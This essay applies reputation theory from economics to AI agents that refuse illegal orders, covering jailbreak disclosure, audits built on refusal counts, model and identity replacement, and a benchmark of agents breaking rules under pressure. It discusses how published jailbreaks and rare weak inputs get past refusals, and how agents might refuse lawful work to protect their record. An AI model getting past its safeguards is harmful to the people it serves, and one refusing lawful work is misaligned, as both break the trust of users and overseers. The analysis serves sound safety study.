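The developer saves 1 by not maintaining the safeguards, whatever the coercer does. In a single round, it would therefore not maintain them, the coercer would attempt coercion, and each would get 1. If the developer could commit to maintaining them, it would get 2.

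Coercers can't see the safeguards, only whether a month passes without a public jailbreak. Suppose 90 per cent of months pass without one if the developer maintains the safeguards, and 30 per cent if it doesn't. If everyone knows the developer is pliable, even a very patient developer can average a payoff of at most about 1.83 in equilibrium. If there is a small chance that the developer is committed, the 1992 theorem guarantees a patient developer an average payoff close to 2.

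But if the developer is in fact pliable, coercers will eventually find out, with probability one, in every Nash equilibrium. Cripps and colleagues prove this for a long-lived player whose type never changes and who faces opponents that each play once, under these conditions:

- Every public signal is possible whatever the players do, so no single signal is proof of anything.
- With enough observations, opponents could tell from the frequency of the signals which action the player was repeating.
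- Opponents have only one best response to the committed type's action, and against that response a pliable player would do better in a single round by doing something else.

This happens because one failure does little damage to a strong reputation. With the refusal rates from the earlier example, a failure cuts a belief of 0.9 to 0.31, but it cuts a belief of 0.9999 only to 0.998. A pliable developer with such a strong reputation can skip an expensive round of safety testing with little damage to it, so it skips one, and later another. Over the years, jailbreaks become more frequent and observers work out why. The developer can't protect its reputation by convincing everyone that it never skips a round, because observers would then blame every jailbreak on bad luck and it would have no reason to pay for the testing.

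If coercers could see the safeguards directly, the first lapse would expose the developer, and the fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely. A complete log of the agent's replies isn't enough, because even a committed agent can fail at random, so the log can't show for certain whether the agent is committed.

The theorem doesn't imply that committed developers will lose their reputations, and it doesn't apply if maintaining the safeguards leaves a developer better off in every round. A law that made developers liable for each lapse could have that effect, and a pliable developer could then keep its reputation permanently.

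The two theorems are consistent because they hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine fix the initial belief and ask what a sufficiently patient player can expect to earn from the outset. Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and let time run until the belief is too low for the guarantee to apply to that player. In their survey *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2015) conclude that the lower bound on payoffs holds at the outset but becomes irrelevant in the long run if monitoring is imperfect. Cripps and colleagues' theorem does not specify how long this takes. For AI companies that are only a few years old, Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 result may be the better guide for some time.

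Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if uncertainty about the player's type is continually renewed. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10* of a game theory course at MIT, describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which each firm may be replaced at random without its customers knowing. Customers never become certain which type of firm they are dealing with, so each bad result still damages the firm's reputation. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard. That equilibrium disappears if firms are never replaced. It also disappears if they are replaced every period, because past results then provide no information about the present firm.

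### When the method itself becomes public

The 20 refusals restored the official's belief because each was an independent test of the same tendency. Refusals of other requests cannot offset a published jailbreak that anyone can repeat. Suppose the jailbreak works nine times out of ten on the archive agent. Anyone who uses it then faces a 10 per cent chance of refusal, however robust the model is to other requests, and a thousand more refusals of those requests would not change that figure. Until the developer fixes the flaw, informed coercers would use the jailbreak, and the record covers only attempts made without it.

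Publication also affects coercers in more than one way. Suppose the official would gain 100 from the deletion and lose 10 from a refusal, and preparing a serious attempt would use time and expert help worth 20 to her. The table uses the beliefs from the earlier example.

| What the official has | Chance of refusal | Cost of preparing | Expected result of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news of any failure | 97% | 20 | −27 |
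| News of one failure, without the method | 86% | 20 | −14 |
| The same news, and a cheap way to prepare | 86% | 0 | +6 |
| The working method | 10% | 0 | +89 |

News of the failure lowers her belief in the model, but in this example not enough to make her try. The larger danger is that trying now takes less effort and carries less risk. Before publication she might have needed an expert and many attempts, each of which could have alerted the agency's lawyers. Now she can copy someone else's work and will probably succeed the first time. If preparation were easy but there had been no failure, she would still expect to lose about 7.

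Publication also pressures the developer to repair the model, and a repair stops the method from working for anyone. If the repair is complete, the second row of the table applies again and the official stays away. But a patch that blocks only the exact published input may leave close variants working, so she might reasonably doubt that the repair is complete.

The pressure to maintain a good reputation depends on what observers can learn. Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's past investment affects its present quality. If customers learn only from breakdowns that prove low quality, firms with strong reputations invest to protect them. Firms with weak reputations don't invest, and a firm that has broken down never invests again. If customers learn from breakthroughs that prove high quality, firms with weak reputations have the most reason to invest. A developer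 whose model has just failed in public may therefore give up on its reputation unless it can prove it has fixed the problem, for example through a test by an outside laboratory.

### Whether to publish

Publishing a working method before the developer has fixed the flaw gives it to every later coercer, including many who could never have found it themselves. In the example, this turns a coercer's expected loss of 14 into an expected gain of 89. Anyone who thinks the developer will be slow, or that the flaw has no complete fix, has good reason to keep the method private.

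The case for disclosure begins with the fact that secrecy doesn't remove the flaw. Coercers who have already found the method will keep using it, while the agency that relies on the agent doesn't know it needs other safeguards. The developer may also put off an expensive repair if no outsider knows about the problem.

Secrecy also makes the record less informative. Suppose observers know that a developer conceals nine failures in ten. They would then expect a clean log entry from either kind of model, since a robust model produces one 99.9 per cent of the time and a fragile one 98 per cent. Twenty clean entries would raise their belief that the model is robust from 0.31 to only about 0.40, compared with 0.97 if the developer reported every failure. A developer that wants its agents' refusals to deter coercion therefore has a self-interested reason to publish their failures.

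Most of these benefits come from disclosing that a failure happened, and most of the harm comes from publishing the method too early. It seems best to announce the failure promptly and hold back the method until the developer has repaired the flaw or a deadline has passed. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often do something similar. The deadline matters because a developer that controlled the date could delay indefinitely. The drawback of holding back the method is that outsiders can't check a failure without seeing how it happened, so they must trust whoever reports it.

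### What a count of refusals can show

A developer might answer doubts about its model by pointing to a long run of refusals. If a model fails at a constant rate f, the chance that it refuses n independent requests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when f is about 3/n. So after 300 refusals and no failures, an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

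The auditor can extend that claim to future attempts only if they resemble the trials, and coercers choose their attempts. Suppose that one input in a thousand gets past the model's training nine times out of ten, and that the model always refuses the rest. The overall failure rate is then 0.09 per cent, well within the auditor's bound, and 300 randomly chosen tests would miss the weakness about 76 per cent of the time. But a coercer who searches until she finds an input that works, or copies one, then succeeds nine times out of ten.

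Even without a special input, an official who keeps retrying may eventually succeed against a robust model. A log that counts each attempt separately therefore makes the model look safer against such an official than it is.

The attempts in a public record are also a biased sample. A strong reputation keeps casual coercers away, so those who still try are likely to be more skilled or more desperate than the people whose attempts built the record. A more useful test would give skilled testers the time and tools of a serious coercer, and report how much effort they spent as well as how often the model refused. If experts spend 300 hours looking for a jailbreak and find none, that is better evidence about determined coercers than hundreds of routine refusals.

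### How concern for reputation can produce refusals of lawful requests

A developer worried about its record might train its agents to refuse anything that could look bad in a log. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which a similar concern destroys the value of the whole relationship.

Their long-lived player is a car mechanic. Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, but customers suspect that he may be a bad one who replaces every engine. They can see his past repairs but not whether the cars needed them. The right repair is worth u to the customer, and the wrong one leaves her worse off by w, which is larger than u. She is therefore better off leaving if his choice of repair doesn't depend on what the car needs.

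Suppose that customers would stop coming after 100 engine replacements in a row, and that a good mechanic has just done 99. If the next car really needs an engine, he is tempted to do a tune-up instead, because a tune-up would prove he isn't the bad type. The next customer foresees this and stays away. So 99 replacements are enough to drive customers off, and the mechanic faces the same temptation after 98, and so on back to the beginning. In Wolitzky's version of the proof, customers always hire a mechanic once they know he is good. If u is 1 and w is 2, nobody ever hires a mechanic of uncertain type who values the next round at more than three quarters of the present one. Without that assumption about customers, he may sometimes find work, but his average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

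The archive agent could end up in a similar position. A log that shows only "deleted" or "refused" doesn't show whether the order was lawful. After a long run of lawful deletions, the agent's record looks like that of an agent that deletes whatever it is told to. Refusing the next order would show that it isn't such an agent, even if the order is a routine clean-up under the retention schedule. Staff who expected it to refuse lawful orders for this reason would stop giving it deletion work.

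Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out when the effect occurs. Customers must be free to stay away, and their staying away must hide what the player would have done. Every action that attracts customers must risk looking like the work of a bad type. The player must also have another action that lowers this risk but is worse for customers, such as the unnecessary tune-up. Finally, customers must not think it too likely that the player is committed to acting well.

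An AI agent may escape the trap on that last point. In the mechanic's game with u = 1 and w = 2, customers always come if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that he is committed to the right repair. Users could plausibly put the chance that high for a model with fixed weights, trained to refuse illegal orders and carry out lawful ones, though nobody appears to have measured what they believe. But if customers think every kind of commitment is unlikely, the mechanic gets regular work only if the honest type is far more probable than the bad type.

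The analogy is also weaker where the same people use an agent every day. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives, and an agency that has used its archive agent for a year has more evidence about it than a motorist with a broken car has about a mechanic. Users would also notice wrongful refusals and could complain about them publicly, whereas in the mechanic's game an unnecessary tune-up can only improve his reputation.

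The mechanic also has only one audience, his customers, and he loses when they stay away. A developer wants coercers to stay away but lawful users to keep coming, so refusing doubtful orders might deter some coercers but also lose honest business. Logs that recorded the reason for each order would help auditors separate the two groups, but they might not remove the temptation to refuse too much. Ely and colleagues found that the mechanic's problem persists even if customers learn how past repairs turned out, unless that information is perfectly accurate.

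## Version, family or developer: who carries the reputation when models are replaced

The calculations so far treat the agent that refused last month and the agent that receives the next order as one player, but they are often different models. Suppose the archive agent has refused illegal deletions for a year, and the vendor then moves the agency to a newer model. The agent keeps its name, mailbox and log. Whether the log should still deter the official depends on whether the refusals were evidence about one set of weights, a training method or the developer.

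### What each carrier needs

The record of a single model version is the easiest to apply, because identical weights, given the same input and settings, produce the same replies with the same probabilities. But a developer that hosts a model can change how the service responds by changing the filters around the model, without touching the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. The record also stops being useful when the developer retires the version. Shortly before then, the developer has less reason to fix a newly published jailbreak.

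A model family consists of the versions that a developer sells under one brand. A refusal by one version is evidence about the next if the developer trained both to refuse in much the same way, with similar data, the same written rules and the same tests before release. Outsiders see little of this beyond the brand, which a developer can also put on a small, cheap model that it trained quite differently.

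A developer can carry a reputation across all its models as long as it still has its reasons for training them to refuse, such as fear of prosecution or the loyalty of its staff, and still makes that decision itself. A new owner could change those incentives, and a government order could take the decision away from the developer.

Coercers should therefore look at different records depending on what they want. An official who wants emails deleted tonight needs to know how the version now running responds to such orders, while a minister who wants a more obedient model next year needs to know how the developer has responded to such demands. The Department of War, for example, directed its 2026 demands at Anthropic, not at a particular version of Claude. The two records can differ, since a developer that resists ministers can still sell a model that a clerk can jailbreak.

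### When the operator changes what is behind the name

"The archive agent" is the operator's name for a combination of weights, instructions, permissions and stored memories, any of which the operator can change overnight. If the operator rewrites the instructions so that the agent treats every deletion as routine, a year of refusals is weak evidence of how the agent will act the next day, even though the version, family and developer are the same.

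Proposed reputation systems for agents may not detect a change of model or instructions. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a record for software agents in which each entry lists the agent, the task, the method used to check the result, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time and any later dispute. Each kind of work has a separate history, so 500 successful debugging jobs do not count towards a security audit. This sensible precaution would also stop an agent from gaining a reputation for refusing serious crimes by refusing petty ones. But the entry has no separate field for the model or the instructions in use, so if either changed, the old history would stay attached to the new behaviour unless someone also changed the agent's identity.

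An operator that wants its agent's record to deter coercion should publish the agent's model version and the date of each change to its instructions. Observers could then discount entries that predate a change. Without that information, they have to allow for a change at any time.

### What an update does to a belief

The size of the discount depends on how likely a refusal policy is to survive an update. Suppose that it survives with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the new version's policy is in effect a fresh draw, and half of all fresh draws are robust. These figures are illustrative. If the official is 95 per cent sure that the old version is robust, her belief about its successor is

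0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

In Mailath and Samuelson's survey, beliefs follow the same rule when a firm may be replaced by a new one between periods. If another update follows before anyone tests the successor, she applies the rule again. After three updates without new evidence, her belief is about 0.65, and further updates move it closer to the base rate of 0.5 but never below it.

Whether this matters depends on the coercer. With the earlier refusal rates of 99 per cent for a robust model and 80 per cent for a fragile one, an official with b = 0.95 is deterred as long as her belief that the model is robust is above about 0.79. She is still deterred after one update, but a second lowers her belief to 0.72 and she tries coercion. An official with b = 0.9 needs a belief of only about 0.53, and would be deterred until the eighth untested update.

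The calculation applies the same base rate to all models, which is too pessimistic when observers know who made the model. A version's good record is also evidence about its developer, who will train the successor.

Suppose there are two kinds of developer, equally common. Careful developers produce a robust policy in 80 per cent of fresh draws and careless ones in 20 per cent, so the average is still 0.5. An official who is 95 per cent sure that the present version is robust should be 77 per cent sure that its developer is careful. The base rate for this developer is therefore 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2, or about 0.66. The table compares the two calculations.

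| Updates without new evidence | Belief with a base rate of 0.5 | Belief with the developer's own base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The official with b = 0.95 now stays away through two updates instead of one, so a reputation can partly survive the replacement of a model. A longer history helps more. If observers have established that four successive versions were robust, they should put the probability that the developer is careful at about 0.88. The developer's base rate is then 0.73, and they should expect the fifth version to be robust with probability 0.92.

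Continuity between versions makes each version less informative about the developer. If this developer had built each version from scratch, four robust versions would have been four independent successes, and observers would be more than 99 per cent sure that the developer was careful. Yet they would give the fifth version only a 0.80 probability of being robust, because only the developer's habits would carry over.

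### When one version's failure counts against the others

By the same reasoning, a model's failure damages its developer's reputation. In the example, if one version proves fragile, the belief that its developer is careful falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A new family from that developer, with nothing carried over from the old one, then starts at 0.32 instead of 0.5. It needs ten refusals of independent requests to deter the official with b = 0.95, while a newcomer from an unknown developer would need seven.

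In 1996, the economist Jean Tirole built a theory of collective reputation on this kind of inference. Observers see each member's past conduct only imperfectly, so they also judge a member by what the group has done. A new member of a group with a bad name gains less from behaving well, because outsiders still distrust it. It may therefore behave badly and confirm the distrust. New members can suffer for the conduct of earlier members long after those members have left.

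Tirole's theory of collective reputation fits a model family best, since users know the brand well and each version only slightly. The theory doesn't transfer completely, because its group members choose how to behave and a version with fixed weights does not. Any discouragement from a bad group reputation therefore falls on the developer. If coercers judge the whole family by an old jailbreak, better safeguards in the next version will add little deterrence at first, and a pliable developer may decide not to pay for them. The developer could escape the old reputation by proving the improvement through outside tests or by starting a new brand.

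### Replacement that nobody sees

Replacing models can also help sustain a reputation, because it stops observers from becoming so sure of a developer that a lapse would do it almost no harm.

With the figures above and a base rate of 0.5, belief in a new version can't exceed 0.85 before anyone has tested it, however good the old version's record was. One failure would then lower it from 0.85 to 0.22, so the developer still has a lot to lose from a lapse.

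The hidden-replacement model that Wolitzky describes comes from Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001). In the model, competent firms work hard to show that they are not "inept", meaning incapable of more than low effort. An AI developer is in a similar position if outsiders suspect that its safety staff have left or that its managers have changed their priorities.

These models of reputation fit new AI versions less closely. The survey stresses that in all of them the uninformed side does not observe the replacement. Developers usually announce a new version, so observers can discount the earlier record all at once on release day. Hidden replacement better describes silent changes to a hosted model, an operator's swap of one model for another, and changes inside the company.

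The possibility of secret replacement also allows a developer that has given in to recover its reputation, which is impossible in the Kreps–Wilson game. Mailath and Samuelson's survey adapts a model by Phelan (2006) to the previous section's game of maintaining safeguards or letting them slip, except that everyone now sees which the developer does. Suppose that in each round there is a 10 per cent chance that a new developer has secretly taken over, and that half of all new developers are committed. After a lapse, coercers' belief that the developer is committed falls to 5 per cent. If the developer then maintains the safeguards for three rounds in a row, that belief climbs to 14, 30 and 59 per cent. Coercers stay away at 59 per cent, but a developer that is still pliable then lets the safeguards slip, and the cycle starts again.

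For a patient developer the guarantee is stronger. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, prove lower limits on what a long-lived player can expect to earn when hidden replacements occur at random. One limit holds after any history, including a bad one. In the survey's simplified version, it depends on the quantity

−(1 − δ) ln((1 − λ)µ) − ln λ,

where λ is the chance that the player survives each round, µ is the chance that a replacement is committed, and δ is the value of the next round relative to the present one. The closer this quantity is to zero, the closer the guarantee comes to the payoff from full public commitment. Take δ = 0.999 and µ = 0.1. The quantity is 0.110 if a replacement occurs in one round in ten, 0.010 if it occurs in one in a thousand, and 0.016 if it occurs in one in a million.

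Frequent replacement is harmful because old evidence soon concerns a player who has already been replaced. Very rare replacement is slightly harmful because, after a bad history, observers see almost no chance that a committed player has arrived. The guarantee requires replacement to become rare as the player becomes more patient, but not too quickly. Ekmekci and colleagues note that this holds if the game is played very frequently. A large developer that faces illegal or doubtful demands every week and changes its leadership every few years comes reasonably close to this condition. A model version doesn't fit it because it plans nothing and disappears at the first replacement.

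### Names that change hands

If replacement is invisible, someone can buy a good name and use it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is a name that summarises their past conduct. Names always find buyers because clients don't see a change of owner. Good firms can't be the only buyers of good names in equilibrium, because a good name would then prove quality and bad firms would want to buy it too. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, again finds that better firms can't separate themselves from the rest by the names they buy, although a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure.

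The 2001 paper by Mailath and Samuelson also finds that a competent firm is most likely to buy an average reputation, which it can improve. Inept firms prefer either poor reputations, which are cheap, or very good ones, which they can run down, so the best names are the most at risk when they are for sale.

These results apply better to a brand or an agent's name than to a set of weights, since a buyer who runs the same weights in the same way gets the same conduct. A company could buy a vendor known for agents that refuse, keep the brand, and install a more obedient model. Honest customers would keep paying for the old reputation while the new owner quietly did favours for officials. The brand would also keep deterring coercers until they learned that the agents' conduct had changed.

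### When it pays to abandon an identity

An owner can also deliberately ruin an agent's reputation and start again under another name. *Tempting the Agent*, by Federico Gatta, Manuel Naviglio and Francesco Tarantelli, works out when this is profitable in a market where agents sell services. Its example is ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that gives each agent a permanent token with public feedback attached. The owner can create another token cheaply, and nothing in the standard ties a token to a verified person or company.

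The model represents reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is the agent's average customer rating. The maturity is how much recent evidence supports that rating, so a perfect score from three customers counts for less than one from three thousand. Together they determine the volume of business, v, which in the numerical examples is the square root of level times maturity.

In each period the owner can be honest, which earns a fee on the volume and requires spending on quality. It can instead cheat once, keep a share of what customers entrusted to it, pay a reset cost, and continue from a low level and maturity. In the baseline case the fee is 6 per cent of the volume, an owner that cheats can keep 70 per cent, the reset costs 0.05, and a fresh identity attracts a volume of 0.01.

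If reputations change very slowly, the comparison is simple. Consider an owner that values each period at 0.9 of the one before:

- Honesty for ever is worth 0.06v / (1 − 0.9), or 0.6v.
- Cheating once and then being honest is worth 0.7v, less the 0.05 for the reset, plus about 0.005 from the new identity.

Cheating becomes more profitable than honesty once v exceeds about 0.45, which an agent with a level of 0.9 reaches when its maturity passes 0.22. So this owner behaves well while the agent has little track record and cheats once that record is valuable. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 gets 1.2v from honesty and never cheats. In general, without a deposit, a better reputation increases the temptation to cheat if the share a cheat can take, multiplied by one minus the discount factor, exceeds the fee.

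A deposit that the owner forfeits by cheating can help. If the impatient owner must deposit 10 per cent of the volume, and holding the deposit costs 3 per cent of its value per period, cheating is no longer profitable at any volume. But deposits also make honest work less profitable. In the model, a larger deposit never raises the quality that an honest owner chooses, and it may lower it.

A forced change of identity is a harsher penalty than a bad review. An owner that keeps its name after cheating has a lower reputation level, but it retains the maturity of its record and, with it, much of its business. When Gatta and his co-authors solved the model numerically, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations if the cheat had to start over under a new identity. An owner free to choose would presumably change its name only if the new one, minus the reset cost, was worth more than the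 damaged one.

The value of a new name depends on what observers assume about newcomers. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-driven industry dynamics*, study a competitive market in which firms that have done poorly leave and some return under new names. In the steady state, an entrant has the lowest reputation of any active firm. This suspicion makes a new name less useful for escaping a bad record, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers. Chishti and colleagues suggest letting new agents prove themselves through larger deposits, restricted first tasks or demonstrations.

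*Tempting the Agent* contains no coercer and no illegal orders, so its terms must be reinterpreted to apply to lawful refusal. The volume would be the business that depends on being known to refuse, and the proceeds of cheating would be what a coercer offers for one crime. Refusal is harder to sustain than honest service for two reasons. A coercer may also punish refusal, which lowers the income from honesty. And cheating in the model always damages the owner's reputation, whereas a secret deletion of emails may never be discovered, in which case no reset would be needed.

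A developer's record is more credible than one attached to an agent's name, probably because it is harder to discard. An anonymous operator can register a new agent in minutes, but a large developer that wanted to escape its past would have to abandon its brand, its contracts and perhaps its staff, and journalists would still know who owned the new company.

### Measuring whether behaviour survives a change of model

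The survival probability of 0.7 was an assumption. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured something close to it for one kind of replacement, where an operator swaps the model but keeps the persona, memories and tasks. They count a change in behaviour as drift only if it exceeds the variation between two runs of the same agent on the same model.

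Their scenarios came from PACT, a benchmark in which a workplace assistant in a regulated field must choose between options, some of which break the rules. The 96 items covered 12 fields and four conditions: no particular pressure, urgency, insistence by a manager, and an argument that the rule is illegitimate. In each run, the experimenters asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it the scenario, and then challenged its choice. A separate model judged the answers.

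The study tested three open-weight models from different developers, with and without a persona that called rules non-negotiable and three "memories" of having resisted pressure at work. Including repeats, there were 5,760 runs.

| Model | Kept to the rules after pressure | Change when the same test was repeated | Effect of persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | −0.8 points | +5.8 points |
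| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +0.2 points | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |

Swapping GLM for DeepSeek made no measurable difference. Swapping Gemma for GLM lowered the rate by 3.3 points, and swapping Gemma for DeepSeek lowered it by 2.5. The 2.5-point drop is fragile because its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points and is not corrected for the number of comparisons.

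The differences look small but could matter to a persistent coercer, because GLM broke the rules about twice as often as Gemma. If attempts were independent, a coercer who tried ten times would have about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Gemma, and about a 47 per cent chance against GLM.

Asking the models about their intentions would not have revealed any of this, because in every run all three expressed a strong or absolute commitment to the rules before seeing the scenario. An official or auditor who judged a new model by its stated policy would conclude that nothing had changed.

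The operator's instructions did not reliably carry a reputation over to a new model either. The persona and memories clearly helped only Gemma, and without them it would have done worse than the other two models did with them. Kang and colleagues also told each agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not, which had no significant effect.

The experiment is much more informative about an operator that switches vendors than about a model family, because none of the models was a successor to another. The multiple-choice format may also hide differences that would appear in real work, and breaking a workplace rule isn't always a crime. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research that found substantial changes between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that research did not isolate lawful refusal under pressure.

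They also cite a method for training a new version to avoid "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Counting negative flips would be useful for refusals too, because an overall refusal rate can hide them. Two versions may each refuse 99 per cent of illegal requests but fail on entirely different ones, so the new version may carry out an official's order that the old one always refused. If a developer reran on the new version every request the old one had refused, and published how many flipped, observers could replace the assumed survival rate of 0.7 with a measured one.

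## Evidence from people who refuse: laboratory games and no-concessions policies

The theory describes players who calculate exactly. Since the 1980s economists have tested it on people playing for money, and terrorism researchers have studied governments that refuse to pay kidnappers. This work gives some idea of what a reputation for refusing achieves in practice, but it is evidence about AI agents only by analogy, because the refusers are human.

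### Borrowers who repay to be trusted

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, studied reputation with a lending game. One borrower faces eight lenders in turn. Each lender knows what happened in every earlier round and decides whether to lend. A borrower who gets a loan then decides whether to repay it. Subjects earned "francs" that they could later exchange for dollars. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version of the game.

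| What happens | Lender | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Loan, not repaid | −100 | 150 |

An ordinary borrower does best by keeping the money, but he would rather repay than get no loan. In this version, the experimenters gave about a third of borrowers different payoffs, which made repaying the better choice, and told the lenders they had done this. These honest borrowers represent the committed type. Repaying corresponds to refusing a coercer, since both leave an ordinary player worse off now but protect his reputation. Unlike a reputation for refusal, which keeps coercers away, a borrower's good reputation attracts lenders.

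A lender gains by lending only if she puts the chance of repayment above 11/14, or about 0.79. This number corresponds to b in the Kreps–Wilson model, and the thresholds follow in the same way. To lend with eight rounds left, a lender needs to put the chance that the borrower is honest at 0.15 or more, and this threshold rises to 0.79 in the last round. If lenders initially put that chance at 0.33, the model predicts that ordinary borrowers will always repay in the first three rounds, default about one time in five in the fourth, and default more often after that. It also predicts that nobody will lend to a borrower who has defaulted.

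After many repetitions of the eight-round game, play roughly followed this pattern. The default rate rose almost steadily from round to round. But ordinary borrowers repaid more often, and continued repaying until later in the game, than the model predicts. Lenders also sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted.

Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders may have come to the laboratory expecting some borrowers to repay besides those the experimenters had made honest. They called this belief a "homemade prior" and estimated it at 17 per cent. If 33 per cent of borrowers are honest by design and lenders expect 17 per cent of the rest to act honestly, lenders start out expecting about 44 per cent of all borrowers to act honestly, and the first defaults move from the fourth round to the fifth. The estimate was about the same in sessions with 10 per cent honest borrowers and in sessions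 with none.

The sessions with no honest borrowers are the most relevant to lawful refusal. Kreps and Wilson had to assume that entrants suspect the incumbent of being committed. In these sessions the experimenters did nothing to create such a suspicion, but the lenders seem to have had it anyway. Officials might also suspect that an AI agent will refuse them whatever they threaten, even if its developer has never said it would. But the lenders had a lifetime's experience of people who pay their debts, and few officials have comparable experience of AI agents.

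The 17 per cent also rests on little data. As Schmidt points out, Camerer and Weigelt derived it only from the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. He used all the data to estimate what share of moves the model would have to treat as random to fit. In the sessions with no honest borrowers, the model without a homemade prior did no better than coin-tossing, because it predicts that nobody will lend. With a homemade prior, the random share was 48 per cent in the first third of the sessions, 34 per cent in the middle third and 19 per cent in the last. So the subjects came closer to the theory with practice, but the corrections the model needed varied between experimental designs with no consistent pattern.

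Schmidt also calculated how much randomness makes a reputation not worth protecting. With the payoffs in the table, an ordinary borrower will no longer repay in the seventh round if players expect more than about 29 per cent of moves to be random, because the eighth lender is too likely to turn him down by accident. A pliable developer has the same problem if coercers mostly ignore its record, because it suffers the consequences of refusing and they try to coerce it anyway.

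### Changed payoffs and a laboratory chain store

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, gave the model a harder test. They shortened the loan game to six rounds, kept the same lender throughout, and had the experimenters repay automatically for honest borrowers. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, they got much the same results. Then they reduced what an ordinary borrower could gain by defaulting.

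Oddly, the model predicts that lenders should lend less often when defaulting becomes less tempting to an ordinary borrower who has started to randomise. At that stage, lenders lend just often enough to make repaying and defaulting equally attractive to him, and if defaulting tempts him less, a smaller reward for repaying is enough. His repayment rate should stay the same, because it depends on the lenders' payoffs. Both predictions failed. The subjects responded systematically to the change, but in the opposite direction, and no homemade prior can explain that.

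The same odd logic applies to coercion. An indifferent coercer stays away with probability 1/a, where a is the value of being left alone relative to the loss from refusing. If a is 2, the coercer stays away half the time. If the government then agrees to compensate developers for half of what they lose by refusing, a rises to 4 and an indifferent coercer stays away only a quarter of the time. In theory, then, reducing the loss from refusing leads to more attempts at coercion. The behaviour of Neral and Ochs's subjects is a good reason to doubt that real officials would respond this way.

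Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game, which is closer to coercion because the monopolist's reputation is meant to keep entrants out. One monopolist met a series of different entrants over eight periods. "Weak" monopolists, who would earn more in any single period by sharing the market, often fought every entrant in the early periods, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no "strong" monopolists. Selten's backward induction therefore did not describe how they played. But Jung and colleagues also rejected several predictions of the Kreps–Wilson model, and Schmidt adds that homemade priors like Camerer and Weigelt's would not explain the deviations.

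People evidently understand that taking a loss can be worthwhile for the sake of a reputation, and they stop taking such losses as the end of the game approaches. The exact thresholds and probabilities are much less trustworthy than this general pattern.

In theory, it makes no difference whether a player meets one opponent many times or many opponents once each. But *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports that in laboratory chain-store and buyer–seller games, long-run opponents challenged reputation builders significantly more often than one-time opponents did. Reputation builders were more predictable than the equilibrium requires, so an opponent could learn more from testing one. A long-run opponent keeps the whole benefit of what she learns, while most of the benefit of a one-time opponent's test goes to others. An official who works with the archive agent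 every day therefore has more reason to test it than someone with a single request, and a model with fixed weights may be more predictable than any human subject.

### Governments that refuse kidnappers

The American policy of refusing concessions to terrorists began with President Nixon's answer to a question at a press conference in March 1973. Members of the Palestinian group Black September had taken diplomats hostage in Khartoum, and their demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard the news and, hours later, murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, recounts how Nixon's answer became general policy.

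Officials have since defended the policy as a deterrent. In 2012 David Cohen, then an undersecretary at the US Treasury, said that kidnappers seeking ransom preferred not to take American or British hostages, almost certainly because they knew nobody would pay. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested this idea in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* by comparing the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. Eight of those ten are also in the EU group, so the two comparisons overlap heavily. The table gives Jenkins's figures for the share of kidnappings in which the kidnappers won a concession.

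| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The United States and the countries that reportedly pay ransoms differ less than their reputations suggest. Since 2001, kidnappers have won some concession in about one in ten American cases, though not necessarily from the US government, and in fewer than one in four cases involving the other countries.

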